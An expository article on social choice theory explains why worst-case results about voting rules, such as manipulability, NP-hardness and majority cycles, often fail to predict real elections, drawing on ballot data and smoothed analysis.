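# Why worst-case results about voting rules often fail to predict what happens in practice

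## Voting rules and three kinds of worst-case result

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. Its most famous results are theorems about voting. They show that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that under every sensible rule a voter can sometimes gain by casting an insincere ballot. Computational social choice, a younger branch that uses tools from computer science, added theorems about how long an algorithm may need to find a winner, or to find an insincere ballot that helps the voter. Most of these theorems concern worst cases. When researchers run the same rules on simulated votes or real ballots, the problems they describe are often much rarer or milder than one would expect from the theorems alone.

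### One election, counted several ways

A profile is the full list of voters' rankings in one election. A voting rule is a function that takes any profile and returns a winner. Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, made up a small election that shows how much can hang on the choice of rule. The 209 voters of an imaginary country must pick one of three ways for computers to write numbers: little-endian (L), big-endian (B) or unary (U). Their sincere rankings are:

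- 104 voters: L, then B, then U
- 98 voters: B, then L, then U
- 7 voters: U, then B, then L

Plurality counts only first places, so L wins with 104. Under the Borda rule with *m* candidates, a ballot gives *m* − 1 points to its top candidate, *m* − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0, so the points here are 2, 1 and 0. B gets 104 + 196 + 7 = 307 points, L gets 208 + 98 = 306, and U gets 14, so B wins by one point. Under the veto rule, each ballot counts only against its bottom candidate, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. B wins again because nobody ranks B last.

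Instant-runoff voting (IRV), which many papers call the single transferable vote (STV), eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes in each round and transfers each of those ballots to the next remaining candidate listed on it. In this example, IRV eliminates U first, U's seven ballots go to B, and B beats L by 105 to 104.

A candidate wins a head-to-head comparison if more voters rank that candidate above the other than below. B beats L by 105 to 104 and beats U by 202 to 7. A candidate who wins every such comparison is called the Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. B is the Condorcet winner in this profile, but plurality does not elect B. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, because the majorities can form a cycle.

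The preferences in the example are also single-peaked. This means the candidates can be placed on a line, here in the order L, B, U, so that every voter likes candidates less the further they lie from that voter's favourite in either direction. Common examples are preferences over a left-to-right political spectrum and over the temperature of an office. On the line L, B, U, no voter can rank B last. If the number of voters is odd, single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner that is easy to find. It is the favourite of the middle voter when voters are ordered by the positions of their favourites on the line. The middle voter of 209 is number 105, the first one past the L camp, whose favourite is B, so B is the Condorcet winner.

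An L supporter may notice that U has no chance and that the point for second place only helps B, and so submit L, U, B instead. B then drops to 306 points and ties with L. A second such ballot would make L the winner. Manipulation means casting an insincere ballot like this to get a result one prefers to the sincere result. But B's supporters can reason the same way about L. If all 104 L supporters rank B last and all 98 B supporters rank L last, the totals become 208 for L, 203 for B and 216 for U. U wins, even though 202 of the 209 voters like it least. U would also win a head-to-head count of those ballots, beating B by 111 to 98 and L by 105 to 104.

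### Some profile goes wrong

Borda heard the complaint in his own lifetime. According to Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *Strategic Manipulation in Elections*, he replied, "My rule is intended for honest men!" Switching to another rule does not solve the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system in which chance plays no part can be manipulated, and Mark Satterthwaite published the same result for voting rules in 1975.

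Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, put the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in a convenient form. Take a rule that always returns exactly one winner. Let there be three or more candidates, and let voters hold any rankings at all. Then at least one of the following is true of the rule:

- It is dictatorial: the favourite of one fixed voter wins in every profile.
- It is imposing: some candidate does not win under any profile.
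- It is manipulable: in some profile, some voter gets a preferred winner by voting insincerely.

The theorem needs each of its conditions. With only two candidates, no voter can manipulate majority voting, because an insincere ballot can only help the candidate that voter likes less. If imposing rules were allowed, a rule could prevent manipulation by naming two candidates in advance, ignoring the rest and holding a majority vote between the pair. Singh and de Raaij note that this method stops working as soon as three candidates can win, since the theorem then applies to those three. Allowing chance helps only a little. By a later theorem of Gibbard's, which Conitzer and Walsh also describe, a random rule that no voter can manipulate must be a lottery over two unappealing kinds of rule, those where at most one voter's ballot matters and those where at most two candidates can win.

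The easiest condition to relax is that voters may hold any rankings. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the rule that elects the middle voter's favourite cannot be manipulated. A voter to the left of the middle can change the outcome only by pretending to be to the right of the middle, which moves the winner further away from that voter. Some other rules can still be manipulated when preferences are single-peaked, as they are in the Borda election above, which one voter could manipulate.

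Under the theorem, a rule counts as manipulable if a voter can gain by voting insincerely in at least one profile. A manipulable rule may therefore give no voter that chance in a given election. In the 209-voter example, no single voter can gain under plurality; all seven supporters of U would have to switch to B together. Plurality is still manipulable because a single voter can gain in other profiles, such as a five-voter one from Singh and de Raaij. Two voters rank *b* first, two rank *c* first, and the fifth ranks *a* first and *c* second. Ties go to *b*, so *b* wins if everyone votes sincerely, but the fifth voter can elect *c* by voting for *c* instead of *a*.

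Failures of axioms have the same logical form. An axiom is a property that a rule must satisfy on every profile, so a single counterexample counts as failure. For example, one axiom requires that a candidate whom a majority ranks first must win. Borda fails this axiom when three voters rank *a*, *b*, *c* and two rank *b*, *c*, *a*, because *b* gets 7 points and *a* gets only 6, although three of the five voters rank *a* first.

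In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) criticize the usual practice of asking only whether a rule satisfies an axiom, and instead count how often rules violate it. They generated elections with 50 voters from a wide range of vote models and used each rule to elect committees of various sizes. With seven candidates, Borda violated the committee version of the majority axiom about 0.1% of the time and the corresponding axiom about Condorcet winners 12.5% of the time. The theory records both as failures. The percentages depend on the vote models, but that alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

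### Some instance is hard

A different family of theorems concerns running time. Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as fast if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is fast to check. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it. This question, known as the P versus NP problem, has been open since 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*).

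Faliszewski and Procaccia explain the catch with PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. The list 3, 5, 8, 4, 6, 2 can be, because 8 + 6 = 14 and the other numbers also add up to 14. PARTITION is NP-hard. Trying every possible group is infeasible for long lists, because 100 numbers have about 10³⁰ subsets.

Yet a simple method often works well. It keeps a record of every total that some group of the numbers can reach, beginning with 0. It takes the numbers one at a time, adds each to every total already on record, and records any new totals. At the end, it checks whether half the overall sum is on record. If there are 100 numbers and none is above 1,000, no total can exceed 100,000, so the method needs at most ten million additions, which a computer can do quickly. But if the 100 numbers have fifty digits each, almost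 every group may have a different total, and the record can grow toward 10³⁰ entries.

This is consistent with NP-hardness because the input's length depends on how many digits the numbers have. One more digit barely lengthens the input but can make the record ten times longer. Fast methods can also get as close to an even split as one likes, though greater precision takes more time. Faliszewski and Procaccia conclude that PARTITION is easy to solve in a large majority of practical settings.

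An NP-hardness theorem means that, unless P equals NP, every fast algorithm fails on some instances. Those instances may be common, or they may be contrived lists of enormous numbers that no one would need to split. NP-hardness also applies only to problems whose instances can grow without limit, so a single election with three candidates and 209 ballots cannot be NP-hard. In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed the NP-hardness of manipulation as a protection for elections. *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?* (Walsh, 2011) raises the same worry about those hardness results.

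### Every profile does at least this well

Some theorems about voting are good news. They promise that a rule never does worse than a stated level, on any profile whatever.

Proportionality guarantees are worst-case results. Suppose *n* voters approve or disapprove of candidates for a committee with *k* seats. A rule provides justified representation if, whenever at least *n*/*k* voters all approve of the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves of someone on the committee. With 100 voters and five seats, any group of 20 who all approve of the same candidate must include at least one voter who approves of a committee member.

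Other guarantees are numerical. A ranking shows which candidate a voter prefers but not by how much, so a rule that uses only rankings may pick a winner who brings voters less total satisfaction than another candidate would. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian et al., 2026) studies the standard measure of this loss, called distortion. To calculate it, divide the total satisfaction the best candidate would bring by the total the rule's choice brings, then take the largest value of this ratio over all profiles and all strengths of preference that fit the rankings. A rule with distortion 1 would always choose a candidate who brings the most total satisfaction.

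In one version of the theory, voters and candidates are points in a space, and each voter wants a winner close by. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) summarises the bounds for this version: no rule that doesn't use randomness can guarantee a distortion below 3, and some rules achieve exactly 3. Those rules stay within 3 on every profile, but the proof that no such rule can guarantee less again shows only that each one has some bad case.

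Neither claim describes an ordinary election. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) acknowledges this and treats a small distortion more as a sign that a rule does not behave unreasonably than as a model of reality. Ebadian and colleagues point out that preferences in applications often have a structure that may rule out the pathological examples behind the bounds. One of their responses is to compute the best distortion any rule could achieve on the given profile.

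### Why none of this gives a frequency

These worst-case theorems do not establish how often an outcome occurs. That requires either a probability for each profile or a collection of observed profiles, and the theorems include neither. Three candidates allow six rankings, so 209 voters can produce 6²⁰⁹ different profiles, a number with 163 digits. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds whether one of these profiles is manipulable or nearly all of them are. NP-hardness likewise leaves the share of hard instances open, and a worst-case guarantee holds whether elections often come close to its bound or never do.

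When treated as forecasts, impossibility theorems can make voting look more troublesome than it is, and hardness theorems can make manipulation look more difficult than it is. Guarantees tend to understate how well a rule performs, but they hold in any real election that meets their assumptions. By contrast, we can't infer anything about the next election from the mere existence of a bad profile.

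Singh and de Raaij point out that whether rare hard cases matter depends on the problem. Hardness gives little protection against manipulation if a useful insincere ballot is hard to find in only a few elections. But difficulty in finding the winner may be a serious defect even if it is rare, since a high-stakes political election has to produce a winner every time.

### Where test votes come from

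Most experiments on voting rules use artificial votes, and three models for generating them come up again and again.

Impartial culture, the simplest model, draws each voter's ranking independently and uniformly from all possible rankings, so with three candidates each ranking has probability 1/6. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud used it in 1952 to study how often majority cycles occur. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than half of the experimental papers it surveyed on ranked ballots use impartial culture, although researchers commonly agree that it is unrealistic.

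The urn model makes voters resemble one another. The urn starts with one copy of each possible ranking. Each voter draws a ranking at random as their vote, then puts it back with extra copies of itself. The number of extra copies is a parameter α times the number of possible rankings. With three candidates and α = 0.5, the first ranking goes back with three extra copies, so the second voter repeats it with probability 4/9. At α = 0, the model is impartial culture. As α grows without limit, all the votes become identical (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025, *Drawing a Map of Elections*).

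In the Mallows model, votes scatter around one central ranking. A vote's distance *d* from the central ranking is the number of pairs of candidates that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The vote's probability is proportional to φ^*d*, where φ lies between 0 and 1. With three candidates and φ = 0.5, the central ranking is eight times as likely as its exact reverse, which disagrees with it on all three pairs. At φ = 0 every vote matches the central ranking, and φ = 1 gives impartial culture.

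Researchers who need real votes mostly use PrefLib, a public online library of preference data. Mattei and Walsh introduced it in *PREFLIB* (2013) as a central repository with simple file formats. One of the questions behind the project was how far theoretical intractability results are from real instances, according to *A PREFLIB.ORG Retrospective*. The library opened in March 2013 with 40 files from five sources. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) reports that its elections now have from 3 to about 2,600 candidates and from 4 to about 64,000 voters.

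PrefLib holds the formal ballots from all 93 districts of the New South Wales lower house in the 2015, 2019 and 2023 elections, which used IRV, as well as data from voting experiments from French presidential elections. It also includes Formula 1 races, in which each lap counts as a "voter" that ranks the drivers by their times.

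## Majority cycles: always possible, seldom observed

Three voters and three candidates are enough for a majority cycle. Suppose the ballots are:

- voter 1: *a*, then *b*, then *c*
- voter 2: *b*, then *c*, then *a*
- voter 3: *c*, then *a*, then *b*

Voters 1 and 3 prefer *a* to *b*, voters 1 and 2 prefer *b* to *c*, and voters 2 and 3 prefer *c* to *a*. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters would prefer the same other candidate. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem, now called Condorcet's paradox, in 1785.

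A cycle also gives power to whoever sets the order of votes. If the group first chooses between *a* and *b* and then puts the winner against *c*, *c* wins. If it starts with *b* and *c*, *a* wins. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) calls the paradox one of the main arguments against electing officials by head-to-head majorities. The strength of that argument depends on how often cycles occur.

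### Cycles among random votes

Under impartial culture, three voters can fill in their ballots in 6³ = 216 equally likely ways. Twelve of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. In each of the twelve, the voters hold either the three rankings above or their three reversals, in any order.

With very many voters, the figure rises to 8.8%. Each head-to-head contest is a fair coin toss, but the contests are not independent. A ballot that ranks *a* above *b* also ranks *a* above *c* two times out of three, so *a*'s margins over *b* and *c* have a correlation of 1/3. For normally distributed margins with that correlation, the chance that *a* wins both contests is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304. Each of the three candidates has this chance, and at most one can win both contests, so a Condorcet winner exists with probability 0.912. If the contests were independent, cycles would occur 25% of the time.

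Under impartial culture, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of candidates grows. In large electorates, about 18% of profiles with four candidates have no Condorcet winner. The share is 25% with five candidates, 37% with seven and 49% with ten, and it eventually approaches 100%. Cycles can also occur among the losing candidates when there is a Condorcet winner, so the share of profiles with any cycle is higher.

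These numbers come from impartial culture, a very special model. In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) proved that it is close to the worst possible model for three candidates and a very large electorate. Suppose voters draw their rankings independently from some distribution. If each ballot has a 51% chance of ranking *a* above *b*, a large enough sample will almost certainly have a majority for *a* over *b* too. The sample's majorities can differ from the distribution's only where the distribution has an exact tie, so cycles survive in the limit only if all three pairs tie or the distribution itself contains a cycle. Among distributions where all three pairs tie, impartial culture gives cycles their highest probability, 8.8%. Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that this holds for any number of candidates, but they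 proved it only for three.

The theorem does not cover small electorates. In a version of an example from the same paper, an average of 51% of ballots rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, while 24.5% rank them *c*, *a*, *b* and 24.5% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Then *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c* comfortably, but *c* gets 49% on average against *a*. With 101 voters, *c* beats *a* and completes a cycle about 42% of the time. A cycle occurs about 2% of the time with 10,001 voters and practically never with a million.

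The theorem also weakens some explanations for the rarity of cycles. In earlier simulations, the rate of cycles dropped from 8.8% to 5.6% when voters could rank candidates as equal, and the researchers took this as a gain in realism. But as Tsetlin and colleagues point out, almost any change to impartial culture, realistic or not, lowers the rate. Finding out how often cycles occur in politics therefore requires data from real ballots.

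### Cycles in real ballots and surveys

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, searched for Condorcet winners in public elections and online polls while testing a new voting rule. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, searched for them in two collections of profiles, one from Netflix data and one from ranked ballots gathered by FairVote, an American group that campaigns for ranked voting.

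| Data | Profiles | With a Condorcet winner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked-ballot elections | 538 | 99.63% | Todd and Volić |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.69% | Todd and Volić |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% | Todd and Volić |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 73.62% | Todd and Volić |
| Netflix-derived profiles | 11,215 | 99.30% | Durand |
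| FairVote-derived profiles | 10,044 | 99.98% | Durand |

Only 16 of the 1,936 American, Scottish and Australian elections lack a Condorcet winner. The Scottish elections had seven candidates on average, and 1.3% of them had no Condorcet winner, compared with the roughly 37% expected under impartial culture. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation on Ranked-Choice Electoral Outcomes* (2023) reports a similar proportion, 13 of 1,171. Most of those elections filled several seats, as Scottish council elections do, so the two collections may share many ballots.

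Durand's profiles are slight variations on 2,243 real ones from Netflix and 162 from FairVote, so they provide less evidence for the percentages than the same number of independent profiles would. The FairVote ballots probably also overlap with those from Todd and Volić's American elections.

The online polls are the clear exception. Those with a Condorcet winner had nine options and 33 ballots on average. With so few ballots, two options can easily tie, and a tie at the top also leaves a poll without a Condorcet winner. The 26% of polls without one are therefore not all cycles, but they suggest that small groups choosing among many options lack a Condorcet winner much more often than electorates do.

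Both American exceptions were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with roughly 10,000 voters, Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. In a 2022 Oakland school board race, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) notes that Minneapolis voters could not rank all five candidates, and that the cycle there might have disappeared if they could have.

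Few countries use ranked ballots in national elections, so Barbaro and Kurella used 253 post-election surveys from 59 countries. About 424,000 respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the two researchers converted each respondent's ratings into a ranking. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle in place of a Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011. To test how much the results depended on who was sampled, Barbaro and Kurella redrew each survey's respondents 10,000 times. The Peruvian cycle appeared in only about a quarter of the redraws, and in none once they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

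They also checked every set of three parties or candidates within each election, 8,099 sets in all, and found five cycles. The expected number under impartial culture is roughly 700.

Some earlier research suggests otherwise. Barbaro and Kurella name two national elections that probably had a cycle, Denmark's in 1994 and the American presidential election of 2016. They also cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis, who found that most had no strict Condorcet winner. But all of those elections had a party that lost to no other, so the lack of a strict winner seems to be due to ties rather than cycles.

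### Why close elections still avoid cycles

Single-peaked preferences rule out cycles when the number of voters is odd, but no large electorate is perfectly single-peaked. In big surveys, nearly every possible ranking has some supporters. Barbaro and Kurella also found that one dimension rarely captures the ratings. About half the elections needed three dimensions, and another third needed two.

Partial agreement among voters can be enough to prevent a majority cycle. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, describe a 1969 simulation by Richard Niemi in which a consistent majority ranking became more likely as the share of single-peaked voters rose. The 2017 Dutch election shows how this works when the margins are tiny. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368, and D66 also beat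 GroenLinks. Reversing the first two results looks easy, since the margins are only 15 and 8, and would create a cycle.

A cycle is hard to produce here because only one strict ranking helps to reverse both results at once, which is GroenLinks, then VVD, then D66. Voters with this ranking prefer both the left and the right to the centre, and just 50 respondents did. Almost any other added respondent would work against at least one of the reversals or fail to help with it. Adding 16 voters with this ranking would produce a cycle, but 16 respondents drawn at random would almost never all have it. Barbaro and Kurella conclude that several narrow margins in one election do not by themselves make a cycle likely.

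### Adding noise to the worst case

Counting cycles in data does not show whether a theory can predict their absence without assuming an arbitrary distribution of votes. Smoothed analysis is an attempt at such a theory. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed it in computer science to explain the speed of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The constraints define a many-sided solid, and the algorithm moves along its edges from corner to corner in search of the best corner. The path can take exponentially many steps on carefully constructed inputs, but it is usually short in practice.

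A worst-case analysis looks only at the slowest input. An average-case analysis takes the mean running time under some fixed distribution, which may look nothing like real inputs. Spielman and Teng combined the two. An adversary chooses an input *x*, random noise *ε* then changes it slightly, and the smoothed running time is

max over *x* of the expected running time on *x* + *ε*.

An input that is slow only when every number in it has exactly the right value will not stay slow after noise is added. Under this measure, the simplex method runs in polynomial time. Real data often contain similar measurement errors, so the noise is a fairly natural assumption.

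Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, applied the idea to voting. In Xia's model, the adversary assigns each voter a probability distribution over rankings from a permitted set, and can coordinate these choices across voters in any way. Each ballot is then drawn independently from its voter's distribution. Every permitted distribution must give every ranking at least some fixed positive probability, a condition called positivity. The set must also be closed, meaning that it contains its limit points. The number of candidates stays fixed while the number of voters *n* grows.

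### Xia's theorem on cycles

The adversary can create different average electorates by mixing the permitted distributions in different proportions. The theorem depends on whether any of these averages contains a majority cycle, counting each tie in whichever direction helps to form one. If none does, the probability of a cycle shrinks exponentially as *n* grows, whatever the adversary does. If at least one does, the adversary can keep the probability above a fixed positive level for infinitely many values of *n*, so it need not decline toward zero even slowly.

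A small example has one case of each kind. Suppose each voter has an intended ranking of three candidates, and casts it with probability 50% and each of the other five possible rankings with probability 10%.

In the first case, the adversary can choose only between two intended rankings, *a*, *b*, *c* and *b*, *a*, *c*. Every voter then has a 70% chance of ranking *a* above *c*, and the same chance of ranking *b* above *c*. The adversary can make *a* and *b* tie, but a cycle would require *c* to beat one of them. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of that by 2e^(−0.08*n*), which is below 0.1% for 100 voters and below 10⁻³⁴ for 1,000.

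Suppose the adversary instead has a third of the voters intend each of Condorcet's three rankings. On average, *a* then gets 56.7% of the vote against *b*, as does *b* against *c* and *c* against *a*. The noise is as strong as before, but the probability of a cycle approaches 100% as the electorate grows.

An adversary who may assign any ranking to any voter can always produce the second case despite this noise, so the noise alone does not eliminate cycles. One also has to assume that the electorate leans in some direction, as the Dutch voters did when so few of them ranked the centre last.

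### Xia's theorem on symmetric ties

Noise helps much more with another classic impossibility. Anonymity means that the result doesn't depend on which voter cast which ballot. Neutrality means that if the candidates swap names, the winner's name changes accordingly. Resolvability means that there is always exactly one winner. No rule can have all three properties on every profile. Suppose there are two voters, one who prefers *a* to *b* and one who prefers *b* to *a*, and the rule elects *a*. If the candidates swap names, *b* must win by neutrality. But the swap only exchanges the two voters' ballots, so *a* must still win by anonymity.

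Condorcet's three-voter profile causes the same problem. Renaming *a* as *b*, *b* as *c* and *c* as *a* produces the same three ballots. Any single winner would therefore have to change to a different candidate, even though the ballots are the same.

With three candidates, the clash occurs only when *abc*, *bca* and *cab* have the same number of ballots as one another, and *acb*, *bac* and *cba* do too. These conditions amount to four separate equations, which can all hold only if the number of voters, *n*, is a multiple of three. The difference between two such counts typically varies by about √*n* between random draws, so each equation holds with probability around 1/√*n*, and all four hold together with probability of order 1/*n*². Under impartial culture, the share of profiles that satisfy all four is 12 in 216 (5.6%) with three voters and 900 in 46,656 (1.9%) with six.

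Xia's second theorem generalises this calculation. Every rule fails on a profile if some group of renamings of the candidates leaves its ballots unchanged and moves every candidate. If the adversary can create an average electorate with such a symmetry, even the best rules fail with a probability of order *n*^(−*L*/2), where *L* = (1 − 1/*g*)·*m*!, *m* is the number of candidates and *g* is the size of the smallest such group. With three candidates, *g* = 3 and *L* = 4, so the probability is of order 1/*n*². If no average electorate has such a symmetry, the probability falls exponentially with *n*. No rule can improve on these rates for all *n*.

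The two theorems can lead to opposite conclusions about the same electorate. When a third of the voters intend each of Condorcet's rankings, cycles become almost certain as *n* grows, while the probability of the symmetric tie falls like 1/*n*². A cycle requires only three majorities of any size, but the tie requires exact equality, which random variation soon upsets.

Breaking ties alphabetically favours some candidates, which violates neutrality, and breaking them by one chosen voter's ranking favours that voter, which violates anonymity. Xia showed that with such methods, rules based on points, such as plurality and Borda, can violate anonymity or neutrality with a probability of order 1/√*n* for *n* voters, if the permitted distributions can average to impartial culture. Xia's alternative considers only rankings whose number of ballots no other ranking shares, takes the most common of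 these, and elects the tied candidate it places highest. With *m* candidates, this lowers the probability to order *n*^(−*m*!/4), the best possible when *m* is even.

### Which failures survive noise

Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, extended this reasoning to a range of axioms. In their slightly narrower model, the adversary picks a profile and then the same kind of noise disturbs every ballot. A profile can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters with each ranking. In a large electorate, a little noise moves this point only a little. If the profiles that violate an axiom fill a solid region, the adversary can choose one in the middle, and the noisy profile will still violate the axiom. If they all lie on or very near a thin surface, such as the set of exact ties, noise will almost always move the profile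 away from them.

In the earlier five-voter example, Borda violates the majority axiom because *b* beats the majority's favourite *a* by an average of 1.4 points per ballot to 1.2. That gap is wide enough that small changes to the share of voters with each ranking don't change the winner. Flanigan and colleagues found that noise also doesn't remove plurality's and Borda's failures to elect the Condorcet winner. With or without noise, all the rules they studied violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that if *a* wins, *b* cannot become the winner unless some voter changes their order of *a* and *b*. Majority cycles also persist under noise.

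Noise does remove most failures in which a small group changes the result, including insincere voting and violations of the participation and monotonicity axioms. The group must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, because a group that small can change the result only when the election is very nearly tied. Noise also makes ties rare under most rules. Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their number of head-to-head wins, is an exception. In a three-candidate cycle each candidate has one win, and a small change in the votes leaves that three-way tie in place.

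Flanigan and colleagues also studied Arrow's theorem, perhaps the best-known impossibility result in the field. In their version, with three or more candidates, no rule can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, elect any candidate whom all voters rank first, and avoid having a dictator. Noise resolves this conflict, but for a disappointing reason. If a rule elects voter 1's favourite on every profile except one, voter 1 is technically not a dictator, yet noise almost never produces a profile where the exception matters. They therefore proposed a stricter axiom, which also requires that no voter be a dictator in the neighbourhood of the given profile. They left open whether noise can resolve Arrow's theorem in that form.

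Flanigan and colleagues also questioned positivity, because a small shock rarely makes people reverse their whole ranking. The earlier guarantees on how fast failures disappear depend on the probability of the least likely change. If that probability falls by a factor of 10, it takes about 1,000 times as many voters to get the same guarantee. The team therefore derived new bounds for Mallows noise, where large changes to a ballot are much rarer than small ones.

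How easily noise breaks ties depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose that, before noise is added, all voters rank *a* and *b* in their top two places. Under the veto rule, *a* and *b* tie unless some ballot puts one of them last. With six candidates and φ = 0.1, noise does this to a given ballot with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, so with 1,000 voters the tie remains at least 90% of the time. Small swaps near the top of the ballot are enough to break ties under plurality, as are small swaps anywhere on the ballot under Borda. If φ drops from 1/5 to 1/10 with six candidates, doubling the number of voters keeps ties about as rare under those two rules, while the veto rule requires at least 16 times as many voters.

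### What if voters change their minds together?

All these theorems require the noise to affect each voter independently. Flanigan and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it seems doubtful for elections, where a scandal or a televised debate can shift many voters in the same direction.

Xia responds that the adversary can already correlate voters' underlying preferences at will, and only the remaining noise has to be independent. This covers many shared shocks, because the exponential bound holds for every choice available to the adversary, including preferences that result from a scandal. In the two-ranking example, every supporter of *a* could switch to *b* and *c* would still lose to both. The bound does not cover shocks that move preferences outside the permitted set. If there is a 1% chance that some event turns that electorate into Condorcet's three equal groups, the probability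 of a cycle will stay near 1% or higher however many people vote.

Voters who copy one another weaken the result in a different way. If 100,000 people vote in 100 equal blocs, the noise averages out over only 100 independent draws. In the two-ranking example, the bound on the probability of a cycle is then about 0.07%, which is still small but no lower than it would be with 100 independent voters.

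Barbaro and Kurella in effect ran a smoothed analysis that starts from real elections instead of an adversary's choice. They added a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating in their surveys, 10,000 times for each election. Cycles appeared in more than 5% of the runs in only four of the 253 elections, and even for Peru in 2011 the figure was 10.7%. Because this noise was also independent, the experiment does not directly test shared shocks. But each survey took place after an election, so its ratings already reflected the campaign's scandals and debates, and none of the 253 contains a cycle that remains after weighting. If one treats these elections as independent draws, that record is compatible with a true rate between zero and about 1.2%.

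## When more support makes a candidate lose, or voting backfires

Noise usually removes violations of several axioms, including two that require that support not backfire. Monotonicity requires that a winner still wins if some voters rank that candidate higher and keep the other candidates in the same order. Participation requires that no voter or group of voters can get a result they prefer by staying home. A violation of participation is called a no-show paradox.

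IRV violates both axioms. Take 17 voters:

- 6 voters: *a*, then *b*, then *c*
- 5 voters: *c*, then *a*, then *b*
- 4 voters: *b*, then *c*, then *a*
- 2 voters: *b*, then *a*, then *c*

Candidates *a* and *b* have six first places each and *c* has five, so *c* is eliminated. *c*'s five ballots pass to *a*, who beats *b* by 11 to 6. If the last two voters, who had ranked *b* first, instead move *a* to the top, *a* has eight first places, *c* has five and *b* has four, so *b* is eliminated. *b*'s four remaining ballots pass to *c*, who beats *a* by 9 to 8. The extra support made *a* lose because it changed *a*'s opponent in the final round.

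The new profile also contains a no-show paradox, in which voters get a better result by not voting. Eight voters now rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, and their last choice, *c*, wins. If five of them stay at home, *a* has only three first-place votes and is eliminated first, and *b*, their second choice, beats *c* by 7 to 5.

Plurality and Borda never violate either axiom, because they add up points. Moving a candidate up a ballot can't lower that candidate's score or raise anyone else's, and a ballot that ranks *b* above *a* never gives *a* more points than *b*.

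### Moulin's theorem

A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In 1988, Hervé Moulin proved that no such rule satisfies participation on every profile if there are at least four candidates and enough voters.

To see why, suppose some rule did both. If *a* is winning and another voter arrives who ranks *a* first, *a* must still win, since otherwise that voter would have done better to stay home. It follows that *a* cannot win if *b* beats *a* by a larger margin than anyone beats *b*. If *a* did win, we could add voters who rank *a* first and *b* second until *b* had overturned every defeat but was still ahead of *a*. This is always possible because the margins in a profile are either all odd or all even, so the two margins differ by at least two. Then *b* would have to win as the Condorcet winner, but *a* would also have to win because every added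 voter ranks *a* first.

We can now apply the test to 15 voters. Three rank the candidates *a*, *d*, *b*, *c*; three rank them *a*, *d*, *c*, *b*; five rank them *d*, *b*, *c*, *a*; and four rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, *d*. The table shows who wins each head-to-head contest and by how much, before and after four more voters arrive with the ranking *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*.

| Contest | 15 voters | 19 voters |
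|---|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | *b* by 3 | *a* by 1 |
| *a* against *c* | *c* by 3 | *c* by 7 |
| *a* against *d* | *a* by 5 | *a* by 9 |
| *b* against *c* | *b* by 9 | *b* by 5 |
| *b* against *d* | *d* by 7 | *d* by 3 |
| *c* against *d* | *d* by 7 | *d* by 3 |

With 15 voters, *a* beats *d* by 5 and loses to no one by more than 3, which rules out *d*. Similarly, *d* beats both *b* and *c* by 7 and loses to no one by more than 5, which rules out *b* and *c*. So *a* must win. The four new voters rank only *c* above *a*, so by participation the winner must now be *a* or *c*. But with all 19 voters, *c* beats *a* by 7 and loses to no one by more than 5, which rules out *a*, and *b* beats *c* by 5 and loses to no one by more than 3, which rules out *c*. No candidate can win, so no such rule exists.

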